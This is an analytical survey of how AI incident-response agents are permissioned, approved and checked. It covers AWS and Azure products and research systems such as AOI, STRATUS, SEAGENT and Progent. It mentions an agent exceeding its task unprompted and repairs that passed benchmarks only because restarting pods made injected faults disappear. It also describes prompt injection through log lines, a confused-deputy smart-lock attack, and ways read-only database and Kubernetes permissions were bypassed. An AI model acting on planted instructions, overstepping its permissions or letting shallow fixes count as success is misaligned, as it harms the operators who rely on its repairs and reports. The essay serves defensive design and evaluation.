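AWS DevOps Agent has two sets of permissions that are easy to confuse. One set governs what people can do with the agent, such as reading an investigation or sending it a message. The other is attached to a role that the agent uses, and governs what the agent can do to the company's resources. The "read-only policy" in AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* restricts an employee's use of the product, not the agent's own access.

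Sending the agent a message and approving its actions require different permissions, so a company can require that different people request and approve a repair. AWS also lets a company decide separately who can approve a single operation and who can approve a stage of a repair plan.

Making a change requires a further role, separate from the one used for investigation. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, set this up three days after the launch and described how it works:

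1. The customer registers the role and turns directed actions on.
2. The agent proposes an operation on a particular resource, and an operator approves it.
3. AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, a short-lived set of permissions that covers only that operation and resource.
4. AWS carries out the request only if both the role and the session policy allow it.

AWS DevOps Agent can build a session policy only from operations on a list that AWS maintains. It also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and the operator approves. It won't delete databases, servers or other resources, so people must delete them with their own credentials. It also won't change the boundaries that limit its permissions, or pass a role to another service, since that service might then do things the agent couldn't.

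These extra limits matter because the role itself can be very broad. The first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions for the role, allowed ten named operations. The version Takayama found in August allows almost everything except identity and account management. Customers can write a narrower policy, and probably should, because the role is the only one of these limits they fully control.

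Two of AWS's original ten operations could change the monitoring that an investigation relies on. One edits alarms, and the other edits the rules that turn log entries into metrics. AWS requires approval for each change, whereas Microsoft gives even a Reader agent standing permission to alter monitoring.

AWS's arrangement is also closer to good emergency access than a token that lasts for a whole investigation. When someone approves a network change, the agent gets a credential for that change only. Code that the agent writes during an investigation is restricted even more tightly, because it runs in an isolated environment where a proxy allows only read-only requests to AWS. The code therefore can't alter AWS resources, whatever the model generates.

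Turning on directed actions still adds risk. In June, AWS listed the agent's lack of tools for changing resources first among its safeguards against prompt injection. With directed actions on, an attacker who plants instructions in a log could at least get the agent to propose a harmful repair to a tired engineer. Customers can also connect their own tools, and AWS makes them responsible for ensuring that those tools are read-only.

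### Approval while customers wait

Microsoft's sample approval request resembles the payment incident. The agent reports that high memory usage is slowing a production service, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. It doesn't mention that the restart will erase the contents of memory. In the matching example for Autonomous mode, the agent restarts a service and reports that memory usage is now normal, but almost any restart would have that effect.

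These are only illustrations, but they show how little information an approver may have. A better request would state what evidence the repair will destroy, whether anyone has saved it, and which other causes the agent has ruled out. The approver could then refuse a restart because nobody had copied the service's memory, even without knowing what was wrong with the service.

Approval also prolongs the outage, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify the wait. Suppose it takes five minutes, and a wrong repair adds an hour to the outage. Let p be the chance that the proposed repair is wrong, and q the chance that the approver catches a wrong one. Approval saves 60pq minutes on average, so it shortens outages only if:

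60pq > 5

If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, the approver has to catch at least 42% of the wrong repairs for approval to save more time than it takes. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect approver saves only three minutes per repair on average, which is less than the approval takes. Approving repairs without reading them saves no time and may still cause most of the delay.

The result is very different for irreversible repairs. If a wrong repair could destroy days of customer data, a much slower approval process is worthwhile even when mistakes are rare. This supports AWS's refusal to delete resources. It also suggests letting agents make some reversible changes on their own, such as adding another copy of an overloaded service, provided the change doesn't destroy evidence.

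Microsoft lets teams set the run mode separately for each response plan. It suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns that the team always approves. But a team may always approve a repair because it is right or because nobody reads the requests any more, and Jarmak's warning about reflexive approval makes the second explanation quite likely. It would be safer to switch only after checking, some days after the approved repairs, whether they had fixed the underlying faults.

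AWS requires approval for every change, which can be slow when the repair is obvious. The agent can also make only the changes on AWS's list of supported operations, which can cause further delay. In one test, Takayama deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and proposed a plan that included adding a rule, but it couldn't carry out the plan because that operation wasn't on the list. In a real outage, an engineer would have had to add the rule by hand. In a second test, with a missing network route, the agent asked for approval and restored the route, and the application worked again.

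The wording of approval choices could also matter. In AWS's record of approvals, *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as example button labels. An engineer who expects several more requests during an outage has an obvious reason to choose "Approve Broader".

### One agent for the diagnosis and the repair

Approval is a weak check if the approver knows only what the agent has reported. Both products let the same agent investigate a fault, propose the repair and carry it out. AWS says its agent also checks that each action is safe before taking it and confirms afterwards that the issue is resolved. In the payment incident, an agent that attributed the fault to the database connections would restart the service, see latency fall and confirm that its own repair had worked.

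In November AWS added a "Fast agent" that shows a preliminary root cause while the main investigation is still running. This could save minutes, but an engineer who has already seen one explanation may be slower to accept another. Customers can turn the Fast agent off.

AWS offers some ways to challenge a finding. An engineer can fork an investigation at any message and pursue a different explanation without altering the original. AWS also keeps a journal of the agent's steps that the agent can't modify, so the engineer can see what the agent read before it reached a conclusion.

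Azure SRE Agent keeps less of the evidence. Microsoft says the agent never saves raw query results and discards them when the conversation ends, or earlier if it runs out of room. It saves the conversation and a summary of symptoms, causes and successful repairs for use in later investigations. Discarding the raw results protects customers' data, but if the original logs have expired, nobody can check the finding against the data the agent used. A wrong cause could then remain in the summary and influence the next investigation.

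### What broad reading exposes

AWS warns that if a customer restricts the agent too narrowly, it may miss causes in the networks, databases and other infrastructure that an application depends on.

Logs often contain personal data, and AWS does not filter it out of the agent's summaries. An employee who can read an investigation may therefore see customer details from a log they aren't allowed to open. Since August, customers have also been able to let the agent decrypt data with keys held in AWS's key service. This permission might help diagnose a fault in an encrypted payment queue, but leaving it in place between incidents would be risky.

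AWS advises customers to remove personal data before it reaches the logs, which protects it from every reader, not just the agent. Where that isn't possible, temporary permission seems better suited to reading sensitive sources than to making repairs. An engineer could give the agent access to one encrypted store for an hour, once it had shown why ordinary telemetry wasn't enough.

### How well the agents do

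The most impressive results come from AWS's own customer stories. AWS reports that an investigation at Western Governors University, an online university in the US, took 28 minutes with the agent, compared with an estimated two hours without it. Zenchef, which makes restaurant software, used the agent to trace a fault to a code change in 20 to 30 minutes and estimated that this would otherwise have taken one to two hours. Both are single incidents that AWS chose to publish, and the times without the agent are estimates, not measurements.

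Outside tests are less favorable, but they are also small. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* found that the agent was very good at finding evidence but could confidently name the wrong root cause, and advised readers not to apply its fixes blindly. Takayama's test covered two faults from a prepared demonstration, so it is better evidence of how approval works than of how often the agent is right. When the product became generally available, InfoQ (2026) reported that many developers in a Reddit discussion asked who would be accountable for its mistakes. AWS now logs who approved each action, but that person may have had only the agent's diagnosis to rely on.

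None of these reports compares similar incidents handled with and without an agent. Such a comparison would need to measure more than the time taken to restore service, because the restart in the payment incident would have looked very successful by that measure. Counting how often the same fault returned over the following month would have revealed the mistake.

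## AOI: an experiment with separate diagnostic and repair agents

The Azure and AWS products let one agent diagnose a fault, repair it and check the result. AOI, the cloud-diagnosis design from March 2026, splits this work among four agents, only one of which can change the system. In tests it clearly outperformed the system in *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025). *AOI* attributes this result to separating read access from write access, but its experiments provide little evidence for that explanation.

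### Four agents and three stores

The Observer plans the investigation and tracks hypotheses, but never sends a command to the system. The Probe runs read-only commands, for example to list pods or fetch logs. The Executor makes changes. The Compressor shortens command output for the Observer.

The agents exchange information through three stores, and each agent has different access to them:

| Agent | Raw command output | Tasks and hypotheses | Compressed evidence |
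|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | No access | Read and write | Read |
| Probe | Write | Read | No access |
| Executor | Write | Read | No access |
| Compressor | Read | No access | Write |

In one test, the testers deleted a storage class, a Kubernetes setting that databases need to obtain disk space. Several databases couldn't start, and the services that depended on them crashed. AOI works in repeated iterations, and one of them went roughly like this:

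1. The Observer read the compressed evidence from the previous iteration and its own summaries of earlier ones. It could then choose to probe, make a change or submit an answer. It asked the Probe to check the databases' requests for storage.
2. The Probe ran the commands and saved the output. One line reported that the storage class "local-storage" was not found.
3. The Compressor collapsed repeated lines, and a language model condensed the rest to fit a fixed limit.
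4. AOI's software stored the compressed text for the Observer to read in the next iteration.

The Observer concluded that the missing storage class was the cause and told the Executor to recreate it. It then had the Executor delete the stuck storage requests and restart the services, and sent the Probe to confirm that all 12 pods were running. The task took 13 iterations and 19 minutes.

The diagnosis was sound because the agent found an error message naming the missing setting before it changed anything. However, the design doesn't guarantee that order. *AOI* states that changes happen only after the agents have gathered and verified enough evidence. But in the published algorithm, the Observer alone decides when they have done so, and it could call the Executor in the first iteration.

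The Executor accepts only commands that match one of 47 approved patterns, and it can request a quick check from the Probe before acting. These limits might stop a dangerous command, but a pattern that permits restarts also permits premature ones. AOI uses separate agents to run diagnostic and repair commands, but one model directs both agents. Separation of duties would require someone other than that model to approve the repair.

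### A summary of a summary

The Observer never sees the original output of a command. One appendix says the Observer decides on raw evidence, but the access table and the algorithm both contradict this.

The Observer loses detail about earlier findings over time. In iteration 4, it can read the Compressor's account of what the Probe found in iteration 3. From iteration 5 onwards, it has only its own summary of that account.

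In the payment incident, an important clue was how often the checkout service repeated its requests. If the Compressor collapsed thousands of identical log lines into one and dropped the count, the Observer would miss that clue. The Compressor might also shorten "timed out waiting for a connection" to "ran out of connections". The Observer would then treat a guess about the cause as something the Probe had observed.

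Some summarising is hard to avoid because logs can be far longer than a model can usefully read. STRATUS summarises too. Zhao and colleagues recommend linking each summary to the original records, which should be easy in AOI because it already stores the raw output. Whoever approves a repair could then check the line in the raw output that the repair depends on.

### The results on AIOpsLab

The AIOpsLab benchmark injects faults into small cloud applications running on live Kubernetes clusters. These applications respond to the agent's actions, unlike the recorded failures that Kim and colleagues used, so a bad repair can make things worse.

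The evaluation used 86 tasks. The agent must detect whether anything is wrong in 32 of them, find the faulty component in 28, identify the kind of fault in 13 and make a repair in 13. The evaluation compared AOI with STRATUS and the benchmark's simple reference agent, using two fairly weak models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B, the second of which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

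| Model and measure | System | Detect | Locate | Classify | Repair | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one run | Reference agent | 25.0 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one run | STRATUS | 78.1 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one run | AOI | 90.6 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, best of five | STRATUS | 75.0 | 32.1 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, best of five | AOI | 100 | 53.6 | 30.8 | 46.2 | 66.3 |
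| Qwen3-14B, average | STRATUS | 41.3 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, average | AOI | 66.9 | 27.9 | 7.7 | 23.1 | 38.6 |

"Best of five" counts a task as solved if at least one of five independent runs succeeds. The average is the share of all runs that succeed. The two scores can differ widely. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each task on each run would average 20%, but its expected best-of-five score would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

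The average is the better guide to whether an engineer should trust a report, because five runs may produce five different diagnoses and the engineer doesn't know which one the benchmark would mark as correct. AOI with Qwen3-14B solved only 14 of the 86 tasks in all five runs. *AOI* also compares its best-of-five score of 66.3% with 57.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the reference agent, but Sonnet had only one attempt at each task.

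Best of five is even less suitable for repairs. AOI solved three repair tasks in every run, but not always the same three. A company has only one live system, and a failed repair may leave it in a worse state for the next attempt.

The detection scores also need care, because only three of the 32 tasks have no fault. An agent that always reported a fault would score 90.6%, which is exactly what AOI scored with GPT-4o-mini. STRATUS got the same score with the stronger GPT-4o by passing every task with a fault and failing all three without one, presumably because it reported faults that weren't there. AOI's developers don't give the GPT-4o-mini results task by task, so it is unclear whether AOI did the same, though with Qwen3-14B it recognised a healthy system in 10 of 15 attempts.

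AOI still led when the detection tasks were excluded. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 39% of the other 54 tasks, compared with 22% for STRATUS. With Qwen3-14B, AOI averaged 22% and STRATUS averaged 11%.

The GPT-4o-mini comparison is still rough. Most of the figures for STRATUS and the reference agent match the ones Chen and colleagues published, so AOI's developers probably took them from there. Each system also ran only once per task, and AOI's overall score with Qwen3-14B ranged from 31.4% to 41.9% across runs.

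### Did separation cause the gain?

*AOI* plausibly argues that the Observer can explore safely because it can't change anything by accident, and that the Executor acts only once there is enough evidence. However, STRATUS already separates reading from writing. Its detection and diagnosis agents are limited to read-only commands, and only its mitigation and undo agents can make changes.

With GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 13 more tasks than STRATUS. Nine of them were detection, location or classification tasks, for which STRATUS also uses read-only agents, so separation can't explain most of the lead. It might explain some of the other four, which were repairs. The STRATUS mitigation agent plans a repair, inspects the system and runs the commands, while in AOI the agent that plans the repair can't run commands.

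AOI also differs from STRATUS in its memory, its summaries, its task list and the way it handles errors. Its developers didn't isolate the effect of separation, which they could have done by giving one agent both the Probe's and the Executor's tools and leaving everything else unchanged. Their ablation study, which compares versions of a system with different parts removed, varies only the Observer's training and the prompts it receives, so every version keeps the separation.

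The untrained version of AOI averaged only 1.9 exploration steps per task, which also counts against the idea that safe exploration produced the gain. A step can include several commands, but the agent was still far from making full use of its freedom to explore.

Training the Observer raised the average to 10.9 steps. It got better at detecting and classifying faults but worse at locating them. Given five runs at each of 22 location tasks that it hadn't trained on, it succeeded at least once on 7 tasks, compared with 11 before training. In one task, an advertising service had failed. The untrained Observer correctly blamed it after two steps. The trained one kept investigating, found that the product catalogue was also showing errors, and blamed that instead. Wide read access gives an agent more evidence, but also more symptoms that it can mistake for the cause.

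Training the Observer didn't improve repairs. According to *AOI*, this is because the Executor writes the repair commands, so better planning doesn't improve them. The highest repair score in the paper, 76.9%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the reference agent, which doesn't separate these roles. Sonnet is a much stronger model, so this doesn't show that separation hurts, but the choice of model seems to matter more for repairs than separation does.

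Chen and colleagues have firmer evidence that restrictions can help an agent succeed. STRATUS blocks interactive commands, which wait for someone to type a reply. Without its restrictions, 10.5% of the commands it generated with GPT-4o would have hung.

AOI shows that an agent system can separate these privileges and still do well on a benchmark. Its developers didn't measure the harms that separation is meant to prevent, such as destroyed evidence or repairs that break healthy components. Preventing those harms could make separation worthwhile even if it didn't improve the success rate.

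### Undoing a failed repair

*AOI* also says that premature repairs by STRATUS corrupted the system's state. It gives no counts or examples, and it doesn't explain why the damage wasn't reversed, even though STRATUS has a mechanism for doing so.

STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction, meaning a group of changes that it either keeps or reverses together:

1. The mitigation agent records the state of the system and how severe the problem is.
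2. It runs up to 20 commands. No other agent can make changes during this time.
3. It measures the severity again. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

The severity of a state s is a weighted sum:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service-level promises and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity.

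In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30. The undo agent restores the old version and severity returns to 15. Every repair either leaves the system no worse than before or gets reversed, so a series of repairs can't leave the system worse than it started. Chen and colleagues call this guarantee Transactional No-Regression.

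For undo to work, STRATUS needs a way to reverse every command. It saves the description of each Kubernetes object before changing it, and it either refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues tested undo directly, using GPT-4o on AIOpsLab's 13 repair tasks. STRATUS solved two tasks with one attempt per task, three with retries but no undo, and nine with both retries and undo. The test is small, but it suggests that failed repairs leave damage that makes the next attempt harder. AOI's criticism would therefore be reasonable for a version of STRATUS without undo.

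Undo made no difference on ITBench, another benchmark of live cloud faults. STRATUS solved nine of 18 repair tasks with or without it. It solved eight of the nine by restarting the failed pods. The software that injected the faults didn't recognise the replacement pods, so the faults disappeared, the alerts cleared and the benchmark counted the tasks as solved. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting pods might not work against a lasting fault such as a misconfiguration. It wouldn't have worked for long on the payment service either.

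### What undo leaves behind

The guarantee depends on the system changing only when an agent changes it, because Chen and colleagues assume in their proof that reading leaves the severity exactly as it was. But in the payment incident, memory keeps filling and customers keep arriving while the agent reads.

This can also make STRATUS misjudge a repair. Suppose a useful change lowers severity by 2 while growing traffic raises it by 3. STRATUS measures a net rise of 1 and reverses the change. If traffic falls during a useless repair, STRATUS keeps the repair. In both cases it misreads a change in severity, as the agent in the payment incident misread the fall in latency.

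STRATUS would probably have kept the restart of the payment service. Latency fell and the alert cleared, so severity dropped. Its rule protects the service's health but doesn't test whether the agent understood the fault.

The undo agent could not have recovered the evidence either. It can recreate a deleted pod from its saved description, but the new pod starts with empty memory.

Some effects also reach beyond the cloud platform. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults halfway through a task, gives the example of a payment company that charges a customer, but its reply is lost and the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and restoring the Kubernetes settings won't refund the customer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when applications have their own data or deal with outside systems.

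Customers also experience the failed attempts, so the rise in severity during a repair, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden", is hidden only from the other agents. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab repair tasks, and at least five times on more than 30%. In a real payment service, that could mean several extra disruptions before the agent found a working repair. The average repair task took 13.5 minutes, compared with 73 seconds when STRATUS had only one attempt.

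AOI has no undo mechanism comparable to STRATUS's. When a command fails, its Executor analyses the error and generates a corrected command. A system could combine the two designs by giving its planner no repair tools, as in AOI, and using STRATUS's undo to limit the damage from a bad repair.

### How much authority researchers have tested

Zhao and colleagues place such systems on a scale of five authority levels, based on the most each system did under evaluation without a new human decision. The table shows how many of the 22 systems in their audit reached each level.

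| Level | What the system does | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores or ranks data that somebody supplies | 0 |
| L1, copilot | Retrieves information, explains it and recommends actions | 14 |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries | 6 |
| L3, supervised operator | Makes a specific change after a person approves it | 0 |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Makes reversible changes of a kind that people approved in advance | 2 |

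The L3 row is empty because the audit found no language-model system that researchers had evaluated at that level. This is surprising because companies can already buy supervised agents, and Azure SRE Agent's Review mode and AWS's approved actions roughly belong at L3.

Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence for each system from E0 to E4. E0 is an untested proposal. E1 is evidence from a benchmark, with or without injected faults, and E2 is evidence from records of real production incidents. E3 is a deployment or user study, which shows that people use the system but not that it improves anything. E4 requires a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harmful side effects.

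STRATUS and Nissist are the only two systems at L4, and neither has E4 evidence. STRATUS has only E1 evidence. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Its evidence reached E3 through a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents.

AOI isn't in the audit, but by the same criteria it seems to belong at L4 with E1 evidence, because its Executor makes changes without human approval and its developers tested it only on a benchmark. Zhao and colleagues warn that injected faults may be cleaner than real ones. Benchmarks commonly assume a single fault from a known set, whereas a real outage can have several interacting causes, some outside the company's systems.

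*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that also covers agents, similarly finds that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

Zhao and colleagues found E4 evidence for only one system, Narya, which doesn't use a language model. Narya predicts failures of cloud machines and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Its developers compared outcomes in production over 15 months, which was possible because the set was small enough to measure what each action did. An agent that can write almost any Kubernetes command is much harder to evaluate this way.

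Zhao and colleagues recommend starting a new agent on past incidents, then letting it investigate live alerts in "shadow mode", where it can read but not change anything. Next, the agent can make repairs under supervision. It should make them automatically only after repeated success on a small part of the production system. Zhao and colleagues also recommend returning an agent to shadow mode if it starts attempting unsupported actions or if the telemetry it relies on changes.

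AOI's separation would be useful here whether or not it raises the success rate, because a company could disconnect the Executor, run the other three agents on live alerts for a few months and compare their diagnoses with what the engineers eventually found.

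## AC4A, SEAGENT and what a read-only permission means

Disconnecting AOI's Executor protects a live system only if the Probe's commands are read-only, and somebody has to decide which commands qualify. Permission frameworks for agents require a similar decision about every tool they control. AC4A and SEAGENT, both from 2026, approach permissions very differently, but both depend on people or language models describing each tool correctly.

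### Permissions in AC4A

An agent that needs to add one event to a calendar usually gets access to the whole calendar. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, propose narrower permissions, each consisting of a resource and an action. The application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar's tree runs from years to months to days, so permission for a year covers every month in it. Permission to read the events of June 2026 looks like this:

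Year(2026)::Month(June), read

A question mark stands for any value, so Year(?)::Month(June) covers June in every year. A company could build a similar tree of services, pods and log files for a diagnostic agent.

When an agent calls an application's API, AC4A checks the call before it reaches the application:

1. A permission function, supplied by the application, converts the call and its arguments into a list of the permissions it needs.
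2. AC4A goes through the permissions the user has granted and subtracts what each one covers.
3. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it and shows the user what was missing.

AC4A does this separately for each action, so permission to read June's events doesn't help an agent create one.

The same permissions apply when an agent uses a web browser. A configuration file links parts of each page to resources and actions, and AC4A hides the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page. An agent with read permission for June can see June's events in Outlook but not the button that saves a new one.

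Anything the configuration file doesn't mention stays visible to the agent. If the website's developers later add a delete button, the agent can see it until somebody updates the file. For API calls, the application decides how to treat an operation missing from its list, and Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permission for it, which is the safer default.

### What AC4A takes on trust

The subtraction in step 2 also comes from the application. Let N be what the agent needs, H what a granted permission covers, and R what the function returns as still missing. Sharma and Grossman say the check is safe as long as R never contains anything outside N. This isn't enough. A faulty function that always returned an empty R would meet their condition, and an agent with permission to read June could then read the whole calendar. The function is safe only if R includes everything the permission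 doesn't cover:

N − H ⊆ R

If the agent needs June and July and has permission for June, R must include July. R may also include June, which would cause an unnecessary refusal but wouldn't expose anything.

The sample permission function for a calendar classifies an operation by looking for words such as "create" or "update" in its name, and treats everything else as a read. An operation called delete_event would therefore need only read permission, even though Sharma and Grossman classify deletion as a write. This is only sample code, but AC4A would enforce the mistake because it cannot check what an operation does.

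Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that used Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. They had the agent attempt actions it wasn't allowed to take. AC4A hid July's events from an agent that was allowed to read only June's, and blocked a flight booking until the user granted permission for that flight. They didn't measure how many attacks AC4A stops, how often it blocks legitimate work or how much it slows an agent down.

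### How SEAGENT follows information

AC4A treats a restart request the same way whether the agent has found a fault or has just read a log line telling it to restart the service. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAGENT, which is designed to stop attacks like that log line and also takes into account what the agent has read.

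Their formal model starts with a user's request, q. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it, including the arguments of each tool call and any messages between agents. An action a is a privilege escalation if:

a ∉ T_q

By this definition, restarting the wrong pod is an escalation even if the task required restarting a different pod. But Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance, and for a diagnosis it may stay unknown until the end. SEAGENT therefore relies on general rules that the agents can't waive, an approach known as mandatory access control.

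While the agents work on a request, SEAGENT builds a graph of the users, agents, databases and tool calls involved, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Each tool has five labels:

- what it acts on (local, external or physical)
- what it does (read, write or execute)
- how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high)
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
- whether its output is general or personal

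The rules combine these labels with paths through the graph. One rule blocks a call that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered output from an external tool could have influenced the call.

This would suit a diagnostic agent well. The agent could start with permission to restart a service, then lose it for the rest of the request after reading logs that contain text from customers. But someone might reasonably label the log tool "local" because the logs are on the company's own servers. The rule would then not apply, even though strangers could still put text in the logs.

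SEAGENT also allows any call that no rule covers. When a rule requires it to ask the user, one possible answer creates a permanent exception, so a hurried engineer could weaken the protection for later incidents.

Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. The PocketOS agent apparently needed no such prompting.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged one induces to act for it. In Ji and colleagues' example, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside developer. The agent can't open the user's smart lock, but its hidden instructions make it ask the other agents to unlock the front door. The smart-lock agent has permission to do so and unlocks the door.

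Each agent used only its own tools, so a check of which agent has which tool would find nothing wrong. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that by default they controlled which tools an agent had but did not check whether each call was authorized.

A diagnostic agent that isn't allowed to restart the payment service could ask a deployment agent to do it. SEAGENT can trace the request through the deployment agent to the tool. Its standard rule blocks such calls only if the first agent is unverified, and a company would probably label its own diagnostic agent as trusted. The company would therefore need another rule that requires an engineer to confirm any restart the diagnostic agent could have influenced.

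In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) points out that agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, when one writes to a resource that another reads. Suppose the diagnostic agent recommends a restart in a ticket, and a repair agent reads the ticket an hour later. SEAGENT gives each tool call its own place in the graph and clears the graph after each request, so it would probably miss the connection. Parisel also notes that an agent with no access of its own may still be able to approve another agent's access. Permission to approve a restart should therefore count as an intervention privilege.

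### How well SEAGENT works

Ji and colleagues tested SEAGENT on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAGENT. SEAGENT also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, including attacks planted in a database, which succeeded up to 80% of the time without it. The evidence on confused deputies is much weaker, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them and so only worked through the smart-lock example.

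Ji and colleagues measured wrong refusals on different tasks, from a benchmark called API-Bank. SEAGENT made none on tasks with one or two tools, and wrongly refused two (5.13%) of those with three or more. In both cases, the agent had used Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would remove the protection along with the refusals.

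Checking the rules took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. SEAGENT's memory component, which selects what an agent can recall from earlier requests, took longer. On API-Bank's short conversations, it helped raise the time for a one-tool task from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds, and overall correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. In longer tasks with several agents, SEAGENT used at least 30% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the comparison system. But Ji and colleagues didn't enforce any rules in that test, so it didn't measure how often SEAGENT would block legitimate work.

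### Progent and MiniScope

SEAGENT's rules stay the same from task to task. In the system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, a language model writes rules for each task, specifying which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Progent blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the model proposes new rules, and ordinary software compares them with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

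A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any policy that would allow a new call needs approval. A malicious log line might cause the model to propose permission to restart a service, but that permission would not take effect without approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. The agents did their ordinary tasks about as well with Progent as without it. These results are more impressive because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every request. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

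MiniScope uses OAuth scopes, the permissions that services such as Gmail already offer. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the least powerful set of scopes that covers it, judging a scope's power by how many operations it allows. The user can then allow the scopes once, for the current session or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) report in *MiniScope* that the system added 1–6% to running time. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60% depending on the type of user.

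A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. For example, an engineer might be able to investigate slow payments with either the payment service's full logs or summary metrics from every service. Neither set contains the other, and counting operations won't show which is more sensitive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's developers don't discuss the possibility of such cases.

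Zhu and colleagues also found that Google Calendar's scope names could be misleading. "events.readonly" sounds broader than "events.public.readonly", but it allows fewer operations.

### The read-only hint

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. A server provides the tools, and a client connects the agent to them. The server can mark a tool with "readOnlyHint: true" to indicate that it doesn't modify its environment, and the client might then run the tool without asking the user. If the server gives no hints, the client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes.

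The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. According to the post, a client can use the hints to help decide what to show the user, but guarantees have to come from controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

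A read-only hint may not give an investigator enough information, even when it comes from a trusted server. A developer could honestly mark a memory-dump tool as read-only because it changes no data, although pausing the process for the dump would disturb a latency study. A tool that reveals a password also changes no data, so it could be marked read-only too.

### Permissions that allowed more than reading

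A server may enforce a read-only permission and still allow changes. An early MCP server for PostgreSQL databases ran each query in a read-only mode, but an agent could end that mode through the text of its query. Databases can also contain functions that run with the rights of the function's owner. If a user with read permission can call one, the database may become a confused deputy and make a change that the user couldn't make directly.

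Kubernetes has had a similar problem. It labels requests with verbs such as "get" and "create", and it has labeled some requests to run a command in a container "get" because of how the connection begins. Some monitoring tools had permission to "get" information through the machines in a cluster, so they could also run commands.

In each case, the permission system checked the form of the request but not its effect. Jarmak advises attempting the forbidden operation, which would reveal some of these faults.

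### A policy for one agent

Suppose a company is writing a policy for the agent that investigates its payment service. The company counts an operation as an intervention if it changes the system, disturbs a measurement or prepares for a later change, as some of NIST's "modifying" operations do.

| Operation | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Adds a little load and may expose customer data | Allow, with a limit on query size and card numbers removed |
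| Read a secret | Changes nothing, but may let the agent use someone else's access | Give to another party: a separate service reports only whether two keys match |
| Run a command in a container | Depends on the command, which runs with the container's access | Grant listed commands for a limited time; an engineer runs anything else |
| Take a memory dump | Pauses the process and copies any secrets in memory | Grant one dump of one pod for a limited time |
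| Raise the log level | Changes the configuration and adds load | Grant for a limited time if it needs no restart; otherwise leave it to an engineer |
| Send a test order | Creates a payment and business records | Give to another party: the payments team |

Commands are the hardest to classify. CapScope, the system described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), puts the command line in a separate "execute" category but classifies some programs as reading, including `find`. With a certain option, `find` can also delete the files it finds, so a safe list has to specify options as well as program names. A command run in the payment container may also be able to use the payment service's keys and network connections.

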